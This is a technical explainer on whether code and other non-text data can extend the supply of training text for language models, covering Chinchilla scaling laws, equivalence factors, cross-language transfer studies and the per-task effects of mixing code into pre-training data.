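# Whether code and other non-text data extend the supply of training tokens for language models

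## What it means for code to stand in for text

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns from very large collections of writing, mostly from the web, the supply of which is finite. Developers also train these models on material other than ordinary prose, such as program code, images, video, speech, and sequences that a computer generates from simple rules. If a model learns from this material what it would have learned from more text, the material can make up for a shortage of text. Code is the most natural candidate because it consists of written characters and many developers already include some of it.

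### Why larger models need more text

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts an English token at about 0.8 words. It counts data in tokens because code has no well-defined words and because file sizes vary enormously with compression. But the size of a token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts its model's training data at about 12.5 trillion tokens, but at more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers it compares against. A tokenizer designed for prose may cut code into smaller pieces, so that each token holds less of the code.

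Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model works through a large body of data and adjusts itself to predict each next token. Its average error on text that it has not seen is the loss, and a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to fit the best known of these laws:

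L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text can't be fully predicted. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team trained to test its results.

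Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their estimates show how the demand for text rises:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 20.2 billion |
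| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 205.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 21.2 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 216.2 trillion |

A hundred times more compute therefore calls for about ten times more text. When part of the analysis was repeated on code alone, taken from GitHub, the best model size and the best number of tokens again grew at nearly the same rate.

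The figure of 20 is a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as an empirical calibration rather than a number that follows cleanly from the fitted formula. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that deployed models rarely keep to it, because a smaller model costs less to run and developers are willing to train it for longer. The longer training further raises the demand for text.

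The published constants of the formula also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the constants fitted it poorly and contradicted the 20-to-1 rule. Their own fit is:

L(N, D) = 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 + 1.8172

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with similar amounts of compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a size penalty of about 0.05 and a text penalty of about 0.13. For Chinchilla, both penalties are about 0.08, and their sum is lower. The text penalty is the part of the loss that code would have to reduce to stand in for text.

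The worry about running out of text dates largely from 2022, when the blogger nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications* on LessWrong. The post applied the formula to the large models of the day and argued that data, no longer model size, was limiting performance. It was also pessimistic about code, which it described as a specialised domain whose entire supply was tiny relative to what models could gain from more of it. Later that year, *Will we run out of ML data?*, by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at the research organisation Epoch AI, projected when data would run out, with the earliest date before 2026. The LessWrong post used the original constants, which put Chinchilla's text penalty at about 0.16, roughly twice the corrected value. It therefore overstated how much a model of that size could gain from more text, although larger training runs still need more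 text under the corrected constants.

### Effective tokens and the equivalence factor

Suppose that a developer has T tokens of text and adds X tokens of other data, for instance code. The effective tokens, D_eff, are the amount of fresh text that would have given the same result on its own, with a model of the same size:

L(T, X) = L(D_eff, 0)

The two quantities in brackets are now amounts of text and of other data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) introduced this way of counting in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, for models trained first on text and then on Python. Researchers have since used it for many other comparisons. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, measures the benefit of a better training method by how much data a standard method would need to reach the same loss. For its best recipe on 200 million tokens, it estimates about 5 times as much.

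The equivalence factor is the number of fresh text tokens that one token of other data replaces. It comes in two forms:

Average factor = (D_eff − T)/X

Marginal factor = (∂L/∂X)/(∂L/∂T)

The average factor is the total gain from non-text data divided by the number of non-text tokens. The marginal factor compares the effect of adding one more non-text token with that of adding one more text token, given the data already in the mix.

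Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion code tokens, and it performs as well as a model of the same size trained on 65 billion text tokens. The code has contributed the equivalent of 15 billion text tokens, so the average factor is 15/50, or 0.3. Suppose also that after the first 40 billion code tokens, the model already matched one trained on 64 billion text tokens. The last 10 billion code tokens then added the equivalent of only 1 billion text tokens, so each was worth about a tenth of a text token. A developer deciding whether to collect more code needs this lower figure, but published results more often give the average.

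The same arithmetic applies to repeated text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) defines the value of a repeated token with a formula of the same form as the average factor, and measures it on models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. In a second epoch, or full pass over the data, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After eight epochs, with only 5 training tokens per parameter, the average had fallen to zero or below. A negative value means that the extra training did harm, and the definition allows for this with code too. Some fitted formulas do not, because they treat additional data as a discounted amount of fresh text that can never fall below zero. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that pass.

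Small errors in the loss also cause large errors in the factor. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 50 billion to 65 billion text tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.023. If the measured loss of the mixed model is off by 0.005, its effective tokens shift by almost 4 billion, and the factor could be anything from 0.22 to 0.38. The problem grows as the curve flattens. Chai and Xiong therefore read their values from measured one-epoch runs instead of inverting a fitted law. They found that, on the same experiments, the inverted law missed a trend that the measured curves showed.

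### Worth for what purpose

An equivalence factor is only meaningful for a stated target. The narrowest target is the loss on held-out text. Code is at a disadvantage here because most of what it contains (syntax, variable names, indentation) seldom occurs in prose. A broader target is a set of language tasks, such as answering questions or summarising a passage. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) chose this target to compare mixes of text and code in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, because they considered loss no longer a good measure once models have learned from different kinds of data. They averaged the scores on 19 tasks. The definition of effective tokens still applies if a score replaces the loss.

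The choice of tasks then matters a lot. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found that a higher share of code improved results in mathematics and in tasks with formally structured output, but could harm results in tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. An average over many tasks therefore partly reflects how many of each kind it includes. If the target covers all tasks, including programming, a code token may well be worth more than a text token, because prose teaches little programming. A single training run can thus yield a factor that is above 1, near zero or negative, depending on the target.

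A comparison between code and text should also specify what the text contains. Chinchilla's training data included 4% code from GitHub, so even the standard formula does not describe pure prose. A model may learn something new from the first code tokens in a mix, so a developer whose data already include code should expect less benefit from adding more.

### Replacement and addition

A replacement experiment holds the total number of tokens fixed and swaps some of the text for code, while an addition experiment holds the amount of text fixed and adds code to it. Petty and colleagues ran both kinds, which they called "competitive" and "additive", with models of about 374 million parameters. Their replacement runs all used 132 billion tokens in total, of which between 0 and 90% were code. Their addition runs all used 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code.

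A replacement experiment holds training compute constant and shows whether it is better used on code or on text. The results become hard to interpret when the share of code is high, because a model trained on very little text may not have learned enough language to process the question. An addition experiment better matches the situation of a developer who has used up the available text. However, the mixed model also trains for longer, up to twice as long in Petty and colleagues' experiment, so a better result may come from the longer training rather than the code. They therefore built text-only datasets of the same total size for comparison. Training on these gives the result that code would match if each code token were worth one text token.

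The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same code. In a replacement experiment with a total of D tokens, the mix matches text alone only if D_eff = D, which requires an average factor of 1. Code with a constant factor of 0.3 fails this test at every share but passes an addition test at every share. A replacement experiment that shows no loss is therefore strong evidence in favour of code, provided that the target was sensitive enough to detect a loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw no deterioration when code made up as much as half of the data, which is the origin of the claim that code can double the supply of text.

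The break-even share is the largest share of non-text data at which results on the target are no worse than with text alone, and the average factor there is 1. The best share is where the marginal factor is 1 and a swap in either direction would make results worse. If the worth of code declines as its share grows, the best share is smaller than the break-even share. Between the two, replacing more text with code makes the model worse, although the mix still performs at least as well as text alone.

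### When a factor of 0.3 is worth having

Training is data-constrained when the scarce input is unique text rather than compute. The developer in the example above has 50 billion text tokens and cannot obtain more, so code helps even at a factor of 0.3, raising the effective total by 30% to 65 billion. Another developer has plenty of text but a fixed compute budget. This developer could train on 100 billion text tokens, and replacing half of them with code reduces the effective total to 65 billion. The mixed run uses about 54% more compute than the text-only run that it matches.

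Even when text is scarce, a developer can repeat the text it already owns instead of adding code. A second epoch over the 50 billion text tokens takes as much compute as one pass over the 50 billion code tokens. If the values measured by Chai and Xiong apply, the second epoch brings the effective total to between 94 and 101 billion, far above the 65 billion from adding code at a factor of 0.3. But repeated tokens lose value with more epochs. In their experiments, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. Code with a factor of 0.3 becomes more useful than another epoch of text once the tokens in that epoch are worth less than 0.3 of fresh ones. A developer can also use both.

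How far code extends the supply of text then depends on the factor, the break-even share and the stock, which is the number of unique tokens that developers could use. The effective total is T plus the average factor times X, and X cannot exceed the stock unless the developer repeats code. With a break-even share s, a developer can add code to T tokens of text to make a mix of T/(1 − s) tokens without any loss on the target. Beyond that share, a code token is worth less than one text token on average, but adding code may still help until the marginal factor reaches zero. In another invented example, a developer with 10 trillion text tokens and a break-even share of one half would need 10 trillion code tokens to reach 20 trillion. With only 1 trillion usable code tokens, each worth one text token, the effective total would be 11 trillion.

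## Measuring transferred data by matching loss

Loss allows a finer comparison than the task scores of Muennighoff and colleagues because it falls smoothly as training data grow. A researcher can therefore convert a given loss into an amount of data. Hernandez and colleagues relied on this conversion in their Python experiments, and later researchers have applied it to pairs of human languages.

### The procedure

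The researcher chooses a target, such as Python code, and sets aside a sample for testing. The researcher then trains models of one size from scratch on the target alone, each on a different amount of data. Their losses on the test sample form a reference curve of loss against target data. Next, the researcher trains another model of the same size on a fixed amount of target data and some other data, either mixed together or one after the other. If the other data help, this model reaches a lower loss than the reference curve shows for the same amount of target data. The effective amount of target data is the amount at which the reference curve reaches that lower loss. Subtracting the target data actually used gives the amount that the other data replaced.

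Hernandez and colleagues trained models on text and then on Python. They call the second stage fine-tuning and write D_F for the amount of Python in it. D_T, the "effective data transferred", is the additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the first stage. In one example, they trained a model with 40 million parameters on text and then on 300,000 characters of Python. A model of that size trained only on Python needed about a thousand times as much of it to reach the same loss, so D_T was about 300 million characters.

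The result also depends on how many times the reference models train on their data. Hernandez and colleagues trained each model until its test loss stopped improving, which took between 1 and 10 epochs for code, whereas the Chinchilla formula describes training on each token once. A reference model that repeats its data needs less unique data to reach a given loss, so the same amount of other data will seem to replace less of it.

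### What text is worth to a model of Python

For pre-training, Hernandez and colleagues used either 24 billion characters of text or an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python. They varied the size of the model and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude each. When Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
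|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The exponent β means a model ten times larger transfers about 2.4 times as much data. The exponent α is small, so D_T grows slowly with the amount of Python. For text, a tenfold larger model raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold larger Python dataset.

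Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 million characters of Python. After pre-training on text, the formula gives:

D_T = 1.9 × 10^4 · (10^8)^0.18 · (10^9)^0.38 ≈ 1.4 × 10^9

After pre-training on the mix, it gives 3.2 × 10^9. Adding the Python that the model did read brings the totals to about 1.5 and 3.3 billion characters, or 15 and 33 times the original dataset. These multipliers fall quickly as the dataset grows:

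| Python available (characters) | Multiplier after text | Multiplier after text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 92 | 260 |
| 100 million | 15 | 33 |
| 300 million | 6.6 | 13 |

All of these amounts are in characters, and the value of k depends on that unit because D_F has an exponent below 1. At about three characters per token, 100 million tokens are 300 million characters, which gives a multiplier of 6.6 after pretraining on text. Entering the number of tokens instead would incorrectly give 15.

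The example is within the range of the experiments, though a billion parameters is close to the largest size tested, since Hernandez and colleagues describe GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) as two orders of magnitude larger than their models. They restrict the formula to cases where D_F is at most 10% of the amount of Python at which the model has nearly stopped improving. Their example of scarce data uses 300 million characters, so 100 million should qualify for a large model. The effective totals are also well below the 22 billion characters of Python in their dataset, so the reference curve covers them. Individual measurements can still differ substantially from the formula's predictions. For the 40-million-parameter example above, the formula gives a D_T of about 470 times D_F, roughly half the measured value.

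If the model read all 24 billion characters of text, and these replaced 1.4 billion characters of Python, then each character of text was worth about 0.06 characters of Python. The multiplier of 15 is not an equivalence factor between text and Python. It is large because there was so little Python to begin with.

Even code in other programming languages was a weak substitute for Python. In the example, making such code half of the pre-training data raises the transferred amount by a factor of only 2.4. The advantage is greatest when the model has seen almost no Python, and in that case an extrapolation to the size of GPT-3 gives a factor of about 11. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a larger advantage, and concluded that training on Python is much better than training on other languages like it.

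Pre-training on text could also hurt performance. The smallest models, with about 1 million parameters, did worse after pre-training than when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Adding much more Python did not remove this disadvantage. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that the earlier training leaves the model less able to absorb new material, although they did not test whether better settings would have fixed it. The formula can't represent such cases because D_T is always positive.

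All of these figures measure how much text helps a model of Python. Testing whether code extends the supply of text requires the opposite measurement, with a reference curve from models trained only on text and a second set of models also trained on code. Inverting the existing figures would not give this result. Python files contain English in comments and function names, while most English prose contains no Python, so there is no reason to expect equal transfer in both directions.

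### Unequal transfer between human languages

Human languages provide the largest body of evidence on whether transfer is mutual. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and compiled a matrix of transfer scores among 38 languages, in both directions. For each pair that they measured directly, one model with 2 billion parameters trained on the target language alone, for 42 billion tokens. Another trained on equal parts of the target and a source language until it reached the same loss on the target. If d_mono and d_bi are the total tokens that the two models needed, the definition of the score simplifies to:

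Score = 2 − d_bi/d_mono

A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, of which 42 billion were in the target language, so the source language contributed nothing. At a score of 1, it needed only 42 billion in total, and each source token was worth as much as a target token. The average equivalence factor at a 50% share follows from the score:

Average factor = Score/(2 − Score)

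For example, if the bilingual model reaches the loss after 70 billion tokens, the score is 0.33 and the factor is 0.2. If it needs 100 billion, the score is −0.38 and the factor is −0.16. The negative values mean the source language interfered with learning the target.

Across the matrix, the mean score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. These scores correspond to factors of about −0.10 and −0.16, though the conversion is rough because the published matrix is normalised. The average source language was therefore slightly harmful at this model size and share, but there was less interference in larger models.

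Longpre and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how much language A helps language B and how much B helps A (r = −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but the effects were very unequal between Chinese and Farsi and between Russian and Vietnamese. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages. Yet it lost the most efficiency when a model trained on many languages, which suggests that it gains less from the others than they gain from it. The study directly measured at most 90 of the matrix's 1,444 entries and used a statistical model to predict the rest from how a multilingual model responded to further training on each language. The statistical model explained about 85% of the variation in the directly measured pairs.

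A shared language family is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 684 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. Nearly all of the remaining tokens were Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese had a much lower loss on Chinese, although neither Japanese nor Spanish is related to Chinese. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the many words Japanese and Chinese share. If written overlap drives transfer, the value of code for modeling prose may come largely from its English names and comments.

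### When one language replaces another

*Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, by Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple (2024), studies the more practical case of a developer who has too little text in the target language and plenty in another. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 95% were English and 5% were repetitions of a German dataset of only about 250 million tokens. For reference, they trained other models on German alone, with datasets of up to 100 billion tokens. They then matched the bilingual models to the German-only ones by average accuracy on six question sets translated into German, instead of by loss.

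With English from mC4, a lightly filtered web collection, the models performed like those trained on 5 billion tokens of German. With English from FineWebEDU, a collection filtered for educational content, they performed like those trained on about 10 billion. The English raised the effective amount of German 20 to 40 times. But it took about 95 billion English tokens to replace 5 to 10 billion German ones, so each English token replaced 0.05 to 0.1 German tokens on average. In a further comparison, about 50 billion tokens of FineWebEDU were enough to match the 10 billion German tokens, which would raise that average to about 0.2.

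Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained about 1,000 models of up to 1.43 billion parameters, with Arabic as the target language and 200 million unique tokens of it. Adding English was equivalent to having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic when measured by loss, and 2 to 13 times as much when measured by accuracy on translated science questions. The accuracy gains were largest in the largest models. Jeha and colleagues conclude that English both prevents overfitting to the repeated Arabic and supplies knowledge that the Arabic lacks, and that the loss on Arabic reflects only the reduced overfitting.

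The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the upper figure is weak. The models trained on 200 million Arabic tokens alone scored between 30% and 32% on questions where guessing yields 25%. The largest Arabic dataset in the comparison held 2 billion tokens, ten times the base amount, so a multiplier of 13 would lie beyond the end of the reference curve.

The table compares these results with the Python example. The Arabic figures are based on the assumption that the largest model used its full budget of 97 billion tokens, about 90% of them English.

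| Other data → target | Matched on | Multiplier | Other data per unit of target data | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text → Python | Loss | 15 | 240 | 0.06 |
| English (mC4) → German | Accuracy | 20 | 380 | 0.05 |
| English (FineWebEDU) → German | Accuracy | 40 | 380 | 0.1 |
| English → Arabic | Loss | up to 3 | 440 | 0.005 |
| English → Arabic | Accuracy | up to 13 | 440 | 0.03 |

The factors are low in every row, but the other data outnumbered the target data by hundreds to one. A developer who adds code to a large stock of text has more target data than other data. The first tokens of other data may well be worth more than the average token among 95 billion. These results therefore do not rule out a factor of 0.3 for code at a modest share, but their large multipliers do not support it either.

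### A gap that more data can't close

Whether the factor falls as the other data grow depends on how much of the target they can teach at all. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues is no help here, because it contains no term for the amount of pre-training data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted one that does:

L(p, f) = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is again the loss that no training can remove, and the exponents are specific to this formula. As p grows, A·p^−α shrinks towards zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays constant. Even with unlimited pre-training, the loss exceeds E by G·f^−β, and only more data from the target can reduce this excess.

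He took 15 checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of a model with 2.8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on small samples from five datasets. From his fitted values, one can calculate how much the model could still gain from further pre-training after its last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps or about 300 billion tokens. Endless pre-training from that point would lower the loss by as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by ((A·p^−α + G)/G)^(1/β):

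| Fine-tuning dataset | G | Most that further pre-training could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.570 | 1.2 times the fine-tuning data |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 1.8 times |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 3.4 times |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.548 | 1.1 times |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 40 times |

A positive gap is incompatible with a constant equivalence factor. With a constant factor c, the effective total T + cX would grow without limit as a developer adds other data, but a positive gap limits it to a fixed multiple of T, so only more text can raise the limit. Suppose this multiple is 3 and a developer has 50 billion tokens of text. Code could then add at most 100 billion effective tokens, so the average factor could be as high as 1 with 100 billion code tokens but no more than 0.1 with a trillion.

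Seto and colleagues' German experiments support the same conclusion. However much English data they added, performance in German levelled off unless the German data also grew. Roughly doubling the model's size brought little improvement with 250 million German tokens, and twice that improvement with 1 billion.

Barnett's numbers are too uncertain to carry over to code. His fine-tuning samples held between 10 and 1,100 tokens, he used only one model size, and he chose the formula from several candidates for its fit and simplicity. The ceiling of 40 for the mathematics papers becomes about 21 or 110 if G moves by one standard error in either direction. G also depends on more than similarity. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, and Barnett's explanation is that the genome is mostly unpredictable, with an E of 2.677, and so offers little to learn.

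### What distorts the estimates

Tokenizers split code differently, so the same code can yield different factors. If one tokenizer splits a file into 400 tokens and another splits it into 300, each token is worth a quarter less with the first. Loss per token also changes with the tokenizer, so Longpre and colleagues used a measure of loss that does not depend on the vocabulary. They also found that a vocabulary built for many languages makes training less efficient even when all of the data are in one language. A fair comparison therefore uses the same tokenizer for the reference models and the models trained on mixed data, so that the effect of the vocabulary is not counted as an effect of the added data.

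Code datasets contain prose. In Hernandez and colleagues' non-Python code data, 4.4% came from Markdown files, which programmers mostly use for documentation. If a tenth of a code dataset is English comments, and these are worth as much as other text, the dataset has a factor of 0.1 even if the model learns nothing about language from the code itself. An experimenter can check for this by removing the comments and measuring again. Web pages also contain code, and if the test text includes some, training on code will lower the measured loss without improving the model's prose.

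Hernandez and colleagues tested whether hidden Python in their text could explain the transfer. Without fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They then mixed in a further 0.3% of Python. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was genuine transfer. The test is less decisive than it seems, because each added character of Python was evidently worth about 3.5 characters of effective data. At that rate, hidden Python amounting to less than 0.1% of the text could have produced the original result.

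The quality of the data can change a factor as much as the kind of data. Switching the English data from mC4 to FineWebEDU doubled the amount of German it could replace. Relevant content seems to matter more here than style. When Seto and colleagues selected English on topics close to the test questions, accuracy in German rose by about 2%, compared with less than 1% when they filtered mainly for style. An experiment that compares carefully selected code with raw web text would therefore overstate the value of code in general.

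Selecting reference data more strictly raises its quality but leaves less of it, which forces more repetition. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed high-quality web documents with ordinary ones and varied how strictly they selected the high-quality documents. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of documents, which came to 26 million tokens, and 2.33 with a much broader selection. Researchers who build the reference curve from a small, excellent dataset may therefore overstate the value of other data, since a looser selection of target data would have helped as well.

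The models being compared seldom use equal amounts of compute. Hernandez and colleagues left pre-training compute out of their comparisons, which makes sense for a developer who already has a pre-trained model. In the Arabic experiments, the models without English were trained on at most 20 billion tokens in total, while the largest bilingual model had a budget of 97 billion. Longer training would not have helped the Arabic-only models, because the larger ones were already overfitting. But longer training usually helps where text is plentiful, so an experiment that adds code needs text-only controls like those of Petty and colleagues.

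How well the reference models are tuned also matters. Jeha and colleagues found that adding English lowered their largest model's Arabic loss by 12.9%, while tuning the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that restrains overfitting) lowered it by 3.1% without any English. Tuning alone could therefore have produced about a quarter of the benefit that English appears to give over an untuned reference model.

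Learning-rate schedules can distort the curves. The learning rate controls how far the model adjusts at each step, and it usually rises during a warm-up at the start of training. Hernandez and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps with about 524,000 tokens per step, and acknowledge that training on their small datasets ended before the warm-up did. This probably happened in the worked example above. Its 100 million characters amount to some 33 million tokens, or 64 steps per epoch, so even ten epochs would end long before step 3,000. Later researchers avoided part of this problem. For example, Jeha and colleagues kept the rate constant so that they could compare different points of a single run.

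The remaining source of error is noise in the benchmark, and the German experiments show how much it matters when the reference curve is flat. The German reference curve levels off at around 10 billion tokens. The model trained with FineWebEDU matched 10 billion tokens of German, but its accuracy was also within 1% of that of a model trained on 100 billion. Elsewhere, Seto and colleagues describe a difference of that size as within one standard error. An English token was worth either a tenth of a German one or slightly more than one, depending on which amount is taken as the match.

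## What code adds and takes away, task by task

Muennighoff and colleagues found that average performance across 19 tasks held steady when up to half of the training data was code, but this average may hide large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. Experiments that report each task separately show how much code strengthens some abilities unrelated to programming and weakens others.

### The gains over text-only training

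Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pre-trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, each with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books and papers, from which they removed GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Most of their code came from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed files from GitHub. They measured two abilities other than programming. "Reasoning" is the average accuracy on 11 sets of questions, for example about everyday situations or whether one sentence follows from another. "World knowledge" is the average accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

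The team's main result is that code improved reasoning by 8.2% and world knowledge by 4.2% over text-only training. These are relative changes, from 49.0 to 53.0 points in reasoning and from 9.5 to 9.9 in knowledge. The team compared two models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. One trained only on text, while the other trained on 100 billion tokens each of text and code, followed by 180 billion of text and 20 billion of code. Code therefore replaced 30% of the text in the second model's training data.

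The table shows all four training recipes the team compared, with tokens in billions. The last two columns give the scores after a final training phase on 40 billion more tokens.

| Recipe | Text | Code | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reasoning, final | Knowledge, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 9.5 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 8.1 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
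| Half code, then mostly text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 | 10.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 9.5 | 52.1 | 10.3 |

In the final phase of training, known as cooldown, developers lower the learning rate and give the model more high-quality data. During this phase, the advantage in reasoning shrank from 8.2% to 1.5%, and the advantage in knowledge became a deficit of about 2%. A developer who finishes training this way should expect results closer to those after cooldown.

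The final phase also changed the comparison, because a fifth of its data was code and the text-only model was trained on it too. By the end, code made up about 2% of that model's training data and 29% of the other model's. The first few billion code tokens may therefore provide most of the benefit. In a separate test on the third recipe, a final phase with 20% code improved reasoning by 3.7% and knowledge by 6.8% compared with an equally long one without code. But the final phase also introduced mathematics and instruction examples, which may have helped the text-only model more than the others.

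The order of the data mattered too. The model trained on code first and text later scored 9.5 on knowledge, while the model trained on half code throughout scored 8.1 despite having more text in total. A factor calculated from the total amounts alone would miss this difference. The comparison lacks a model trained on text in two stages, so it can't distinguish the benefit of code from any benefit of staged training.

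Two other headline figures need similar care. Aryabumi and colleagues report a 6.6% improvement in the quality of written answers, judged by another language model on 200 open-ended prompts. The second and fourth recipes produced this gain, which amounts to about 13 more prompts won than lost. After the final phase, the third recipe won 37.7% of its comparisons with text-only training and lost 33.7%, a difference of 4 points, and the standard error of such differences is about 6 points. The other figure is a twelvefold improvement in programming score, from 0.4 to 4.8, which mostly reflects how little a model learns about programming from prose.

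All of these gains come from models with 470 million parameters. For the models with 2.8 billion, the team's percentages compare the recipes that include code with each other. The two-stage recipes again did 6% to 7% better on language than the recipe that used half code throughout, and worse on programming.

### Reasoning and knowledge at different shares

To find the best share of code, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six more models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0 and 100% code. Reasoning and knowledge responded very differently:

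| Share of code | Reasoning, relative to text only | Knowledge, relative to text only |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% higher | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | roughly maintained | 31% lower |
| 100% | 18.3% lower | 86% lower |

Reasoning performance was best at 25% code and fell steeply only above 75%. Knowledge performance was already lower at 25%. In terms of the equivalence factor, 50 billion code tokens were worth more for reasoning than the 50 billion text tokens they replaced, but less for knowledge. Knowledge suffers because programs rarely mention facts such as the capital of a country or the author of a novel.

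The model with 75% code was trained on only 50 billion tokens of text instead of 200 billion, so it would probably have had less knowledge even if the code had no effect. The loss of knowledge therefore does not by itself show that code is harmful. A replacement experiment can show that the factor is below 1, but not whether it is below zero.

These results also cast doubt on the headline gain of 8.2%. The model with 50% code in this series appears to be the first stage of the third recipe above, since both have the same size, mix and number of tokens. That first stage scored 52.0 on reasoning. The model with 25% code scored at least as high, but only 3.4% higher than the text-only model, so the text-only model must have scored at least 50.3. Yet the text-only model in the headline comparison scored 49.0 after twice as much training. Either the two averages cover different questions or the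 headline baseline was unusually weak. The gain of 3.4% is probably the safer estimate.

The kind of code also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced part of the data for a model trained only on web code, keeping the total at 200 billion tokens. Reasoning improved by 2.8% when 20% of the data was markup (such as web pages and documentation files), by 6.3% when 15% was code-related material such as forum threads and notebooks, and by 9% when 10% was synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions. The synthetic dataset contained only 3.2 billion tokens, so the model must have been trained on it about six times.

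However, a model trained only on code can gain a lot from any English, and forum threads and documentation contain plenty of it. When the team used the synthetic problems in the two-stage recipe, where text was abundant, reasoning improved by only 2%. The larger figures are therefore weak evidence of what better code would add to an ordinary mix.

### Adding code without removing text

Petty and colleagues kept the amount of text constant in their addition runs, so these runs can show whether adding code does harm. For each mix, they trained five models from different random starting values. They then fitted a straight line to the scores on each task against the share of code, which ranged from zero to one half.

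Some tasks test whether a model can combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. In one, the model learns to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula that states who did what to whom. It must then translate sentences with structures in positions where it has not seen them. In another, the model turns active sentences into passive ones. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models on these tasks before testing them. The remaining tasks come from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, which the models took without further training.

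The fitted lines give the following scores, in percent. The last column gives scores for models trained on text alone, for the same total number of tokens as the models trained on half code.

| Task | No code | Half code | Text only, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences to formulas, new structures | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Five-digit multiple-choice arithmetic | 19 | 39 | – |
| Active to passive sentences | 78 | 64 | 82 |
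| General knowledge | 24 | 19 | – |
| Reasoning about imagined situations | 56 | 53 | – |
| Meaning shared by related words | 35 | 32 | – |

In translation into formulas, doubling the data with code added about 8 points, while doubling it with text slightly lowered the score. No finite equivalence factor can describe this result, because no amount of text in the experiment matched the gain from code. On the easier sentences, where the only new thing was the position of the words, the models already scored above 90% and code added a point or two.

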